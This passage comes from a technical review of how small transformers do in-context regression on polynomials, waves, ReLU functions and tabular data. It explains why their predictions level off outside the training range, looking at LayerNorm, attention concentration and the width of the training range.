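Naim and colleagues warn against reading more into these results because they trained each model on one degree at a time and never returned to earlier degrees. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the training curves show that the error on lower degrees could rise after a switch. A model's final error on cubics may therefore reflect what it gained from other degrees, what it forgot, or both. A study would have to mix all the degrees throughout training to separate these effects.

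Degrees that fall between the training degrees also pose a different problem from higher degrees. A cubic is a degree-5 polynomial whose two highest coefficients are zero, so a model that had learned to fit every degree-5 polynomial could also fit cubics, even though random training coefficients are almost never that close to zero. No choice of coefficients would let it represent a typical degree-8 polynomial exactly.

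### Choosing between lines and waves

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) mixed different families of functions from the start. Each training prompt used one function from a randomly chosen family, so the model had to work out both the family and the particular function from the context. The model had the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues' model but trained on about a billion prompts, roughly 30 times as many.

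The researchers began with two families of linear functions in 20 dimensions. In one family all 20 weights were non-zero, and in the other only two were. A method that assumes two non-zero weights needs far fewer examples. After 16 examples, a model trained on an equal mixture was about as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone, even though it had to choose between the families. On functions with about four non-zero weights, which belong to neither family, the mixed model's predictions differed from those of both specialised models.

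For curved functions, they used a single input x from a standard normal distribution. Half the training functions were straight lines and half were waves of the form

$$f(x)=\beta\cos(2\pi\omega x),$$

with a random height β and a random frequency ω. They then kept the context fixed and moved the query along the axis. Given examples from a line, the mixed model's predictions formed a good line. Given examples from a wave, they formed a good wave.

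The model failed on weighted sums of a line and a wave. When one of the two made up most of the sum, its predictions were reasonable because a function from a familiar family was a good approximation. When both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. By contrast, a model trained only on lines came close to the best-fitting line.

These sums introduce a new class of functions without requiring larger inputs or function values. The training data gave no indication that a line and a wave could occur together. A formula with both terms would fit the examples, but so would many others, so the model's failure to find the exact sum is understandable. Its poor predictions between the examples are more surprising, since joining neighbouring points would often have given a rough approximation.

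Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves whose frequencies were rare in training. They drew the training frequencies from a gamma distribution with shape 6 and scale 1/6, which has a mean of 1. About 2% of the frequencies are above 2, and about 3 in 10,000 are above 3. Fewer than one in ten million are below 0.01 or above 5, so Yadlowsky and colleagues expected at most about 100 such waves among the billion training functions.

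The model's predictions remained good for fairly rare frequencies and became much worse for extremely rare ones. Large function values can't be the cause, because a higher frequency doesn't make the wave taller. But rarity may not be the only cause, because a fast wave rises and falls many times between neighbouring examples, and many different frequencies can nearly fit the same points. The paper compares the models with each other but not with a classical method that searches for the best frequency, so the results don't separate the effect of rarity from the greater difficulty of predicting fast waves.

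### Adding one combination to the training data

If a model fails on sums because its training data contained none, then adding a few should help, even with sums it has not seen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) tested this in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used four families of waves, the multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, with all inputs between −π and π.

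The researchers trained two models with the 12-layer architecture on equal amounts of data. Both training sets included the four single-wave families. The fifth family was multiples of sin 3x for the baseline model and sums of sin x and sin 2x for the other. The researchers also gave some of the baseline's waves larger weights, so that its training data would include waves as tall as the sums.

The table shows the average squared error after 30 to 39 context examples. The last column gives the error of a guess drawn at random from the function's range of values.

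| Test functions | Baseline | Trained on one kind of sum | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average of four) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| sin x + sin 2x (in the second model's training) | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.10 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.09 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.36 |

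The average error on the six kinds of sum that neither model had seen, including two that are not in the table, fell from 0.051 to 0.0017, a factor of 30. The second model remained very accurate on single waves. Adding one kind of sum to the training data greatly improved predictions for most of the others, including a sum of all four waves.

The baseline was slightly better on sin x + cos x. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this sum is easy because the two functions are so similar. More precisely, any weighted sum of sin x and cos x is a single wave with the same frequency, shifted sideways and possibly taller. The baseline was also fairly accurate on sums of sin 2x and cos 2x, with an error of 0.005. It had the most trouble with sums of two different frequencies, which produce a new shape.

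To make the single-wave families easier to tell apart, the researchers shifted the waves up or down by an amount that depended on the frequency. Sums of two frequencies may therefore also have had an unfamiliar average height, which could have added to the baseline's errors in this comparison.

Products of waves were harder. For sin x · cos 2x, which appeared in none of the training sets, the error fell from 0.023 for the baseline to 0.0076 after training on one other product and 0.0022 after training on four. For the product of all four waves, it fell from 0.051 to 0.0099 after training on one product and 0.0070 after training on four. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report averages that improve with the number of products in training, but these include products the model had already seen. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on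 functions made by putting one function inside another. The model could handle new combinations only if the fine-tuning data included other combinations.

These results support the explanation that the model learns from its training data which kinds of functions are likely. They don't show that it can extrapolate to x-values outside the training range, because all the context inputs and queries came from within that range.

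In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did go outside that range, adding ten context examples with inputs between π and 2π or between −2π and −π. These examples had correct function values, and the queries still lay between −π and π. The baseline's error on familiar single waves rose from 0.00005 to between 0.16 and 0.21, depending on the position tested, which is worse than random guessing. Ten more correct examples could only have helped least squares on known waves. The model trained on one kind of sum was less affected, with errors between 0.003 and 0.015.

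This differs from both an input shift and a query shift because the query was inside the training range, and so were enough of the context examples for an accurate prediction. The models neither ignored the unfamiliar examples nor used them correctly, so a few inputs from outside the range could ruin predictions inside it.

### Random ReLU networks with ten inputs

All the curved functions so far have a single input and a short formula. Naim and colleagues also tested functions with ten inputs, which they generated with small random neural networks. Each network has one layer of 100 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting functions are continuous but not smooth, because they consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp folds. The test therefore shows whether the earlier results depend on smoothness or on having only one input. The researchers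 modelled the set-up on part of the training data for TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables.

The researchers used the same 12-layer transformer and drew a new random network for every prompt, with up to 100 context examples. They drew each of the ten input coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1. Inside this range, the NMSE was 0.229. When they multiplied the function values by ten and left the inputs unchanged, it rose to 0.792. When they instead made the input range three times as wide, it reached 0.768 and then stayed close to 1, the score for always predicting zero.

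An NMSE of 0.229 is far from the near-perfect fits on polynomials, and one reason is that the context does not determine the function. Each random network has 1,100 weights, and the prompt contains at most 100 examples. The two shifted tests are still informative, because they don't make the underlying problem any harder. These networks have no constant terms, so they satisfy

$$f(cx)=c\,f(x)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

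Tripling all the inputs therefore triples all the function values. Someone who knew this property could divide every number in the prompt by three, make a prediction as usual and multiply the result by three, and the NMSE would remain 0.229. Dividing and multiplying by ten would work the same way for the scaled function values.

The comparison also helps to separate the effects of large inputs and large function values. In the test with wider inputs, the function values were only three times as large as in training, but the error was almost as high as in the test with function values ten times as large. The wider inputs must therefore have caused most of the error. Garg and colleagues similarly found that, in 20 dimensions, scaling the inputs increased the error much more than scaling the weights. In ten dimensions, tripling the width of the input range also puts nearly every input outside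 the training range, leaving only about one in 59,000 with all its coordinates between −1 and 1.

In a separate test, Naim and colleagues kept 40 ordinary context examples fixed and moved the query outwards along each of the ten axes. The predictions varied a great deal near the training range but levelled off farther out, at a value that depended on the axis and the direction. Because of the property above, the true function continues in a straight line along each half-axis, so it levels off only if its slope in that direction is zero.

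### What theory guarantees for curved functions

Recent proofs show that transformers can do in-context regression on broad classes of curved functions. The guarantees cover new functions and new inputs, but only those drawn from the training distribution.

*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* describes the weights of a transformer that performs polynomial regression. Its first layers use attention to multiply numbers and so compute the powers of each input, which they store as the list v(x) = (1, x, x², …, xᵈ). The last layer then combines these powers with the context values to produce the prediction

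$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,v(x_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,v(x).$$

Here Σ is a matrix of averages over the training distribution, such as the average of x² or x³. The constructed transformer has these averages built into its weights. Least squares uses the same formula but computes the averages from the inputs in the context. When the context contains many examples from the training distribution, the two sets of averages are nearly equal, and the transformer's prediction approaches the right answer.

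Under an input shift, the average of x² in the context no longer equals the value stored in the weights. Suppose the function is the line ax + b, the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the test inputs are uniform between −3 and 3. The average in the context is then about 3, while the stored value is 1/3. If the rest of the formula still works at this scale, its prediction approaches 9ax + b, with a slope nine times too steep. The predictions are wrong because the formula uses a stored value that is correct only for the training inputs, not because they level off.

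The final step passes the earlier test of scale equivariance, because its prediction is proportional to the context values. But the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy for arbitrarily large coefficients, because it assumes fixed limits on the inputs, the coefficients and the function values. It also assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution. The paper's experiments stay within these conditions, with inputs between −1 and 1 for both training and testing. They confirm that the error falls with longer contexts and more training prompts. The paper extends the method to splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, under similar assumptions.

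Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, cover a wider class of functions. They assume only that the function is bounded and has a certain degree of smoothness, written α. With d inputs and n noisy examples, they prove that a transformer can reach an average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of order

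$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

The rate is "minimax optimal", meaning no method can achieve a faster one for all functions of this kind. The transformer needs only about log n parameters, far fewer than in earlier constructions.

The proof relies on local polynomial regression, a classical method that fits a low-degree polynomial to only the examples near the query. This works well inside the range, where more data means more nearby examples, but a query outside the range may have none. With one input, α = 2 and 40 examples, the method uses only examples within about 0.48 of the query. Since the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a query at 1.5 has no examples within that distance.

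The theorem doesn't cover queries outside the training range, because it requires every input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. Ching and colleagues also limit the transformer's output to a fixed range. This adds no error in their setting, since the functions they consider never leave that range. In their simulations with three inputs, a trained transformer had a lower error than a carefully tuned local polynomial method, on queries that also came from the training distribution.

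A model could therefore be optimal in this sense and still be useless outside the training range. If we know only that a function is smooth, no guarantee could be much stronger. For polynomials of a known degree, a stronger guarantee is possible in principle, because polynomial regression has one. Neither paper shows that a trained transformer achieves it.

### Transformers that make predictions from tables

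TabPFN and similar models apply the small transformers' basic recipe to practical work. They are trained on many synthetic tables. Given a new table, they use the rows with known answers as context and predict the missing answers without changing their weights. Tests of these models usually define "outside the range" by the values in that table, not by the values in the training data.

*TabularMath* (2026) tests nine methods for tables on problems whose answers follow exact rules. Its main results use 100 families of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. One set of test rows is chosen at random, and the other has answers beyond the range of the known ones. The strongest method, TabPFN v2.5, had a median R² of 0.999 on the random rows and 0.76 on the rows outside the range. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the true values, so 1 is perfect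 and 0 is no better than always predicting their average. Always predicting the largest known answer scored −1.67.

TabPFN v2.5 therefore followed the trend beyond the known answers and was the only method with a positive median R² there. However, it got only 7.8% of these answers right, and in 70 of the 100 families it got none right. A prediction can be close enough for a good R² and still miss the exact answer. This matters for comparisons with the small transformers, because error curves like those of Naim and colleagues measure closeness, not exact answers.

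An earlier version, TabPFN-v2, did less well. *From Tables to Time* (2025) uses it to forecast time series and finds that when a trend continues past the values observed so far, its predictions stay within or close to the range of those values. The paper attributes this to the training method, which splits each synthetic table at random into context rows and query rows, so the answers for the query rows usually lie between the smallest and largest answers in the context.

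The small transformers' context examples and queries also come from the same distribution. If the distribution is continuous and the values are drawn independently, a query falls outside the range of k context values with probability 2/(k + 1), which is 18% for ten examples but only 2% for 100. In most of these cases, the query is not far outside. Training therefore includes some queries slightly beyond the context's range, especially when the context is short, but very few far beyond it.

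## Why do predictions level off instead of following the function?

Two parts of the transformer could make its predictions level off. One is the final normalisation, which rescales the last hidden vector just before the readout. The other is attention, which carries information from the context examples to the query.

Naim and colleagues have changed their explanation over successive versions of their paper on polynomials. The first version, *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions* (Naim and Asher, 2025), attributed the problem to the weight matrices in attention. A 2025 workshop paper, *Analyzing limits for in-context learning* by Naim, Bolte and Asher, attributed the boundary values to LayerNorm and the wider failure to "inherent architectural limitations". The current version proves that the final normalisation bounds every prediction, but reports that models trained without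 this step extrapolate no better.

### The ceiling set by the final normalisation

The readout receives the last hidden vector z only after LayerNorm has rescaled it:

$$\text{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here m is the mean of the vector's d entries and s² is their variance. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training sets the vectors γ and β, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

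By the definition of variance, the squares of the entries of z − m add up to ds². After the division, they add up to ds²/(s² + ε), which is less than d. The rescaled vector therefore has a length of at most √d, or 16 for the usual width of 256, however large z was. Multiplying by γ lengthens it by at most a factor of max|γ|, the largest absolute value in γ, and adding β adds at most the length of β:

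$$\|\text{LN}(z)\|\le \max|\gamma|\,\sqrt d+\|\beta\|.$$

The readout multiplies this vector by a list of weights u, adds up the results and adds a constant c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|\hat y|\le \|u\|\big(\max|\gamma|\,\sqrt d+\|\beta\|\big)+|c|=B.$$

Every quantity on the right is fixed once training ends, so each trained model has a single B, and no prompt can produce a prediction beyond it. Naim and colleagues prove that predictions are also bounded with any continuous readout, including a small MLP, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is bounded. Their proof also covers RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. A 12-layer model with RMSNorm had boundary values too.

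A polynomial that isn't constant eventually exceeds any fixed number in absolute value, so no model of this kind can follow one over the whole line. Suppose the bound B is 20 and the examples determine f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2. At x = 100 the true value is 50.2, so the prediction is too low by at least 30.2. These models therefore can't achieve distribution-independent learning of polynomials. They also can't be exactly scale equivariant, because each doubling of the context values would have to double the prediction, which would eventually exceed B. The theorem doesn't rule out following functions such as sin x, whose values stay between −1 and 1.

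The theorem also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. If u has length 1, every entry of γ is 1, and β and c are zero, then B is 16. That is eight times the largest function value in the straight-line training data, so a ceiling at that height would not explain why predictions stop near the largest training value. The workshop paper reports that the levels line up with the training extremes.

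A possible reason is that the normalised vector can vary only in direction. Before the model applies γ and β, nearly every vector has a length of 16, so the prediction has the form

$$\hat y=R\cos\theta+k,$$

where θ is the angle between the rescaled vector and a fixed direction, and R and k are constants of the trained model. To predict a value larger than any in training, the earlier layers must turn the vector closer to the fixed direction than they ever did in training. There may be room to do so before the prediction reaches its maximum of R + k, but nothing in the training data adjusts the layers to use that room.

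### Why the curve becomes flat

When the query is shifted, predictions level off because of how LayerNorm handles very large numbers. A ceiling alone wouldn't flatten them, since they could still swing up and down below it.

The embedding turns a number x into the vector xw + p, where w is a learned direction and p is a fixed vector that includes the position in the prompt. As x grows, xw becomes much larger than p. LayerNorm then removes the size of xw and keeps only its direction:

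$$\text{LN}(xw+p)\;\longrightarrow\;\beta\pm\gamma\odot\frac{w-m(w)}{s(w)},$$

with a plus sign for large positive x and a minus sign for large negative x. Here m(w) and s(w) are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of w.

The table shows the effect with vectors of three numbers instead of 256. It uses w = (1, 0, −1) and p = (0, 1, −1), with γ = 1 and β = 0.

| x | xw + p | After LayerNorm |
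|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −2) | (0.707, 0.707, −1.414) |
| 10 | (10, 1, −11) | (1.162, 0.116, −1.279) |
| 100 | (100, 1, −101) | (1.219, 0.012, −1.231) |
| 1,000 | (1000, 1, −1001) | (1.224, 0.001, −1.225) |

The outputs for 1 and 10 are clearly different, but those for 100 and 1,000 differ by only about 0.01 in any entry, so the attention step or MLP that follows responds to both in practically the same way. The middle entry is still ten times smaller for 1,000 than for 100. A later layer could in principle learn to amplify that difference, but training on small numbers doesn't push it to do so.

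Every attention step and every MLP works on a normalised vector, so each can add only a limited amount to the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the query position is xw plus a remainder of limited size, which contains everything the model has extracted from the context. When x is very large, the remainder is a tiny fraction of the vector. The final normalisation scales the whole vector down, so the readout receives almost the same input whatever the examples were.

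The prediction must therefore approach a constant that depends only on the trained weights and the sign of the query. This fits the measurements in which the levels far from the training range did not depend on the context. The level is the readout's output for the direction of w, so a model can level off slightly below zero even though it can predict much larger values.

### LayerNorm inside the layers

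The LayerNorm steps inside the layers don't create the ceiling B, because the residual stream h bypasses them. With F standing for an attention step or MLP, each update is

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+F(\text{LN}(h)).$$

If the query is 1,000, a component of 1,000w remains in the stream all the way to the last layer. A readout placed there, without the final normalisation, would give

$$\hat y=(u\cdot w)\,x+\text{a term of limited size},$$

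which has no ceiling as x grows, unless u · w happens to be zero.

Removing the final normalisation would replace the plateau with a slope, but the predictions still couldn't follow the function. Far from the origin, their slope would always be u · w, which the examples can't change. It would be the same whether the examples came from f(x) = x or f(x) = −x.

LayerNorm has a stronger effect in networks without a residual stream. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study ordinary fully connected networks, which have no path around a LayerNorm step. They prove that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one LayerNorm anywhere keeps the expected prediction within a finite bound for every input. Without LayerNorm, some training sets make the expected predictions grow without limit.

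They also trained small networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the training range, predictions from the networks without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the data, while predictions from those with LayerNorm quickly levelled off. The position of the LayerNorm in the network made little difference.

Levelling off is wrong for a line that continues to rise, but it can be useful in other tasks. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, the networks with LayerNorm had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without. Extreme predictions were the main risk in that task, and predictions close to the training values were often good enough.

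The residual stream also limits predictions when the coefficients shift, because it carries a number's size forward only at that number's own position. A context label, such as the 4.0 in the pair (0.4, 4.0), can influence the prediction only through attention, which works on vectors already normalised by LayerNorm. Labels of 100 and 1,000 therefore have almost the same effect. If the query stays between −1 and 1, the prediction is bounded even in a model without the final normalisation, though the bound may differ.

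Internal normalisation can also help with regression. The least-squares slope of a line is

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the context inputs and labels. Attention is well suited to the multiplications and sums in this formula, but the formula also needs a division, and LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes weights that use this to produce approximately the least-squares estimate. It also finds trained transformers that mainly use this method, although their outputs don't match the construction exactly. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, two of ten training runs appeared to use LayerNorm for the division. Training can therefore find this use of normalisation, but it doesn't do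 so reliably.

### Networks without any normalisation

ReLU networks are the usual contrast. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. At distance t, its slope differs from a constant by an amount of order 1/t. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps.

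Ordinary networks behaved the same way in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, so the predictions became almost linear as soon as the inputs left that range. The networks failed on parabolas, cosines and square roots, and mostly succeeded on linear functions.

Success on linear functions also depends on the training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. For a function of one variable, this means training on both positive and negative numbers. In their experiments, networks extrapolated poorly when some input coordinates were always positive or never varied during training.

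A ReLU network without normalisation may still be a poor choice for in-context regression on straight lines. Xu and colleagues trained each network on a single function, whereas in-context regression requires the network to multiply the query by a slope that changes from prompt to prompt. The product of two varying numbers isn't a linear function of them.

Every ReLU network has a maximum steepness L, meaning that changing its input by a distance D changes its output by at most LD. Two prompts can have the same context inputs and the same query x, but labels from f(x) = x in one and f(x) = −x in the other. The prompts differ only in their labels, so the distance D between them stays the same as the query moves outwards. The two predictions can therefore differ by at most LD, but the true values differ by 2|x|. For a large enough query, at least one prediction must be badly wrong, even though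 the network's output has no upper limit.

Linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, can do the necessary multiplication. Naim and colleagues describe weights with which one such layer reproduces the prediction of a single gradient-descent step. For one-dimensional lines through the origin, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_iy_i\Big)\,x,$$

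where η is the step size. The part in brackets is an estimate of the slope from the examples, and the layer multiplies it by the query. If the step size suits the spread of the context inputs, the estimate can be close to the true slope, and the prediction continues as a straight line at any distance. The construction leaves out normalisation and puts each input and its label in the same position, so it doesn't describe the GPT-2-style models in the experiments. It does show that following a line indefinitely isn't beyond every form of attention.

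### Removing or rescaling the final normalisation

Naim and colleagues found that removing the final normalisation did not improve extrapolation on straight lines under coefficient shift, which suggests that it is not the main cause of the measured failures. A model retrained without it had an MSE of 25.15 at σ = 9 and 35.98 at σ = 10, compared with 24.48 and 27.06 for the standard model. At σ = 10, the retrained model's error was more than 80% of the error from always predicting zero.

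Removing the normalisation step from a finished model ruined its predictions. This is unsurprising, because the readout was trained on normalised vectors, and the raw vectors can have very different lengths. The model retrained without the step is the fairer test, since all its weights could adapt.

They also tried to raise the ceiling by enlarging γ, which stretches the normalised vector. In some tests they multiplied γ in a trained model. In others they trained a new model, either with γ fixed at 2 or with a large initial γ that could change during training. The table shows the MSE for straight lines, and its last row is calculated for comparison.

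| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| γ × 1.5 after training | 0.18 | 0.41 | 2.54 | 22.78 |
| γ × 2 after training | 0.73 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 17.18 |
| γ × 5 after training | 11.2 | 30.9 | 26.9 | 16.3 |
| Retrained, γ fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 5.76 | 38.68 |
| Retrained, large initial γ | 0.00003 | 0.05 | 6.45 | 37.79 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

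Enlarging γ after training changed the range of the predictions. If all predictions had stayed between −2 and 2, the error at σ = 5 would have been at least 3.5. With γ doubled, the error was 2.19, so some predictions must have gone beyond those limits.

But this improvement is weak evidence of a better fit. Multiplying γ stretches all the predictions, including those that were already right. Inside the training range, the model with γ doubled did worse than always predicting zero. With γ multiplied by five, the error was larger at σ = 2 than at σ = 10, because the stretched predictions were far too large for small functions and happened to be closer for large ones.

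Retraining with a larger γ removes both this damage and the benefit. Training can compensate for a doubled γ by halving the readout weights u, which leaves most of the prediction unchanged. Since the training data contain no large function values, a higher ceiling would not improve the fit.

These tests show that the final normalisation isn't the only cause, but they don't rule out normalisation elsewhere in the model. They all use coefficient shift, where the query stays between −1 and 1 and the large numbers are context labels. A model without the final normalisation still normalises those labels before attention uses them.

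An earlier version of the paper compared straight-line models with and without layer normalisation. The model without it had a lower error at every σ, but the advantage shrank from a factor of ten at σ = 2 (0.003 against 0.03) to 9% at σ = 10 (25.4 against 27.9). Normalisation may therefore account for much of the error just outside the training range, but it can't account for most of the error further out.

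The same version reports that removing normalisation eliminated the boundary values but did not make the predictions correct. For very large queries, the output approached a straight line whose slope and height depended mostly on the trained weights and little on the examples.

### Attention concentrated on a few positions

Attention can also lose information, by giving nearly all its weight to one or two positions. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If the highest of n scores is at least Δ above all the others, the weight on that position satisfies

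$$a_{\text{top}}\ge\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A full prompt in these experiments has 81 numbers. With a gap of 5, the top position gets at least 65% of the weight, and with a gap of 10 it gets at least 99.6%. If the scores grow in proportion to the query, doubling the query also doubles the gap. A head that used to combine many examples may then take almost all its information from one number.

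Naim and colleagues measured this with an effective context size, which is 1 when a single position has all the weight and n when all n positions have equal weight. When query shift made the query range nine times as wide as in training, the effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8.

Even attention this concentrated may not be enough to cause the failure. Two examples determine a line, although each takes up two positions in the prompt, one for the input and one for the label. The first layer has eight heads, which can attend to different positions, and eleven more layers follow. In a standard model, LayerNorm also limits the concentration, because attention computes its scores from normalised vectors and the gap between scores can't grow forever.

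To show what attention does with very large queries, Naim and colleagues analyse a single layer under four assumptions:

- The same linear map embeds every number, with no constant term and no information about position.
- The layer's other linear maps have no constant terms either.
- The query position can attend to every number in the context and to itself.
- There is no normalisation.

Under these assumptions, the output at the query position approaches

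$$x\,a_p+b_{\pm}$$

as x goes to plus or minus infinity. The vector a_p depends only on the weights and on the number p of context entries. The values of the examples affect only b₊ and b₋, which don't grow with x.

The proof depends on the sign of a constant α in each head. The score between the query x and a context number x_j is αxx_j, and the query's score with itself is αx². If α is positive, the query's own score rises far above the rest as x moves away from zero. With α = 1, a query of 10 has a score of 100 with itself and 20 with a context number of 2. The head then attends almost entirely to the query and outputs a multiple of x. If α is negative, the query's own score falls far below the rest. The head then attends to the smallest context number when x is large and positive, or the largest when x is large and negative, so its output stops growing. If α is zero, the head averages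 all the numbers equally, and the query contributes the same share whatever the examples are.

In all three cases, the examples can't change how steeply the output rises, which they would need to do for the model to predict lines. Trained models have position information, normalisation and many layers, so the lemma illustrates the problem but isn't a proof about them. The workshop paper went further and used a similar lemma to argue that attention-only transformers of any depth must fail on inputs far from the training range.

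The first version of the paper made a different, incorrect argument about attention. Naim and Asher reasoned that attention should produce large outputs for very large inputs. Since the trained models' predictions stayed small, they concluded that at least one weight matrix was linear only over a limited range. But multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear for inputs of any size.

That version also reported boundary values in an attention-only model without normalisation, which conflicts with the later finding that removing normalisation eliminates them. The lemma suggests that a model without normalisation could appear to level off if the readout turns a_p into a number close to zero, because the predictions would then rise so slowly that a plot over a limited range looks flat.

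### Replacing attention, or removing it

Naim and colleagues tried to prevent the concentration in two ways. First, they divided all the attention scores by a temperature T, which makes the weights more equal. They did this to finished models and also trained a model this way from the start. Second, they trained models with different attention rules. Besides linear attention, they used sparsemax and entmax, which can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, and CosFormer, which computes the weights without softmax.

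The table shows the MSE for straight lines under coefficient shift. The last row is a model with no attention at all.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| T = 2 after training | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 4.20 | 29.99 |
| T = 1,000,000 after training | 0.27 | 1.19 | 8.93 | 40.75 |
| Trained with a temperature | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
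| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 4.57 | 32.93 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 4.29 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.05 | 5.56 | 37.50 |
| Set regressor, no attention | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.92 |

None of the changes comes close to solving the problem. Slightly flattening a trained model's attention makes little difference at larger σ, and flattening it almost completely makes the predictions poor even inside the training range. The results for degrees 2 to 6 follow the same pattern. The trained model evidently relies on giving some positions more weight than others, so equal weights remove useful information along with the unwanted concentration.

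The models trained with other attention rules are more informative, because all their parameters could adapt to those rules. They are accurate inside the training range, and outside it they lose accuracy at roughly the same rate as the standard model. Linear attention has no softmax to concentrate the attention weights, but its error at σ = 10 is 29.71, so the failure under coefficient shift can occur without that concentration.

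Attention could still contribute under query shift. Naim and colleagues measured the effective context size of 1.8 with the query outside the training range, but they tested the temperatures and the alternative attention rules with the query inside it. They don't report whether a model with flatter attention would follow a line further along the x-axis. The final normalisation would eventually make its predictions level off anyway, but attention could affect how soon they go wrong.

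The set regressor in the last row has no attention or normalisation, so neither the final-normalisation theorem nor the argument about concentrated attention applies to it. Like the simpler networks of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, it uses MLPs and averages over the context pairs. Its error is only 0.00007 inside the training range but 41.92 at σ = 10, which is worse than the standard transformer and almost as bad as always predicting zero.

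So under coefficient shift, a model can fail in much the same way without either component. All the models in the table learned their fitting procedure from examples with small labels, and nothing in their architecture makes that procedure work at other scales. Two tests in the same paper also suggest that scale is a large part of the problem. Rescaling each prompt's labels to a standard size reduces the error at large σ, and the error stays low in a hybrid model with built-in ridge regression, a variant of least squares.

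## How does the distribution of training inputs affect extrapolation?

If a transformer fails because its training labels were small, training it on larger ones should help. Naim and colleagues tried this with straight lines. They trained four models on inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −a and a, changing only a from one model to the next. They then tested all four on inputs between −1 and 1 and coefficients between −σ and σ. The table shows the MSE, with a calculation in the last row for comparison.

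| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

Moderately widening the range of training inputs greatly reduces error. At σ = 10, the model trained on inputs between −1 and 1 has 61% of the error of always predicting zero. Training on inputs between −5 and 5 reduces this to 3.6%, and training on inputs between −10 and 10 reduces it to 1.1%.

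However, most of the improvement comes from bringing the test values inside the training range, so that the model no longer has to extrapolate. For the model trained between −10 and 10, every coefficient and input in the table lies inside that range. For the model trained between −5 and 5, test values fall outside the range only when σ exceeds 5. At σ = 10, its test coefficients extend to twice the training range, and its error is 3.6% of the zero baseline. The model with the narrowest training range reaches the same factor of two at σ = 2, where its error is 2.2% of the baseline. So wider training extends the region where the model is reliable, but these figures give no sign that the model can extrapolate further relative to the width of its training range.

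A ceiling at the largest training value would not explain the error in the second row, which rises from 0.03 at σ = 5 to 1.61 at σ = 10. No function value in that test can exceed 20, and training included values up to 30. However, the test pairs large labels with small inputs, an unfamiliar combination that requires steeper slopes or higher intercepts than any in training.

The model trained on the widest range of inputs fails on every test. At σ = 1, its error is about 5,000 times that of always predicting zero, even though the test inputs lie within that range. Naim and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of an architectural limit, because the training targets were much larger and more variable while the training procedure stayed the same.

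### Precision or range?

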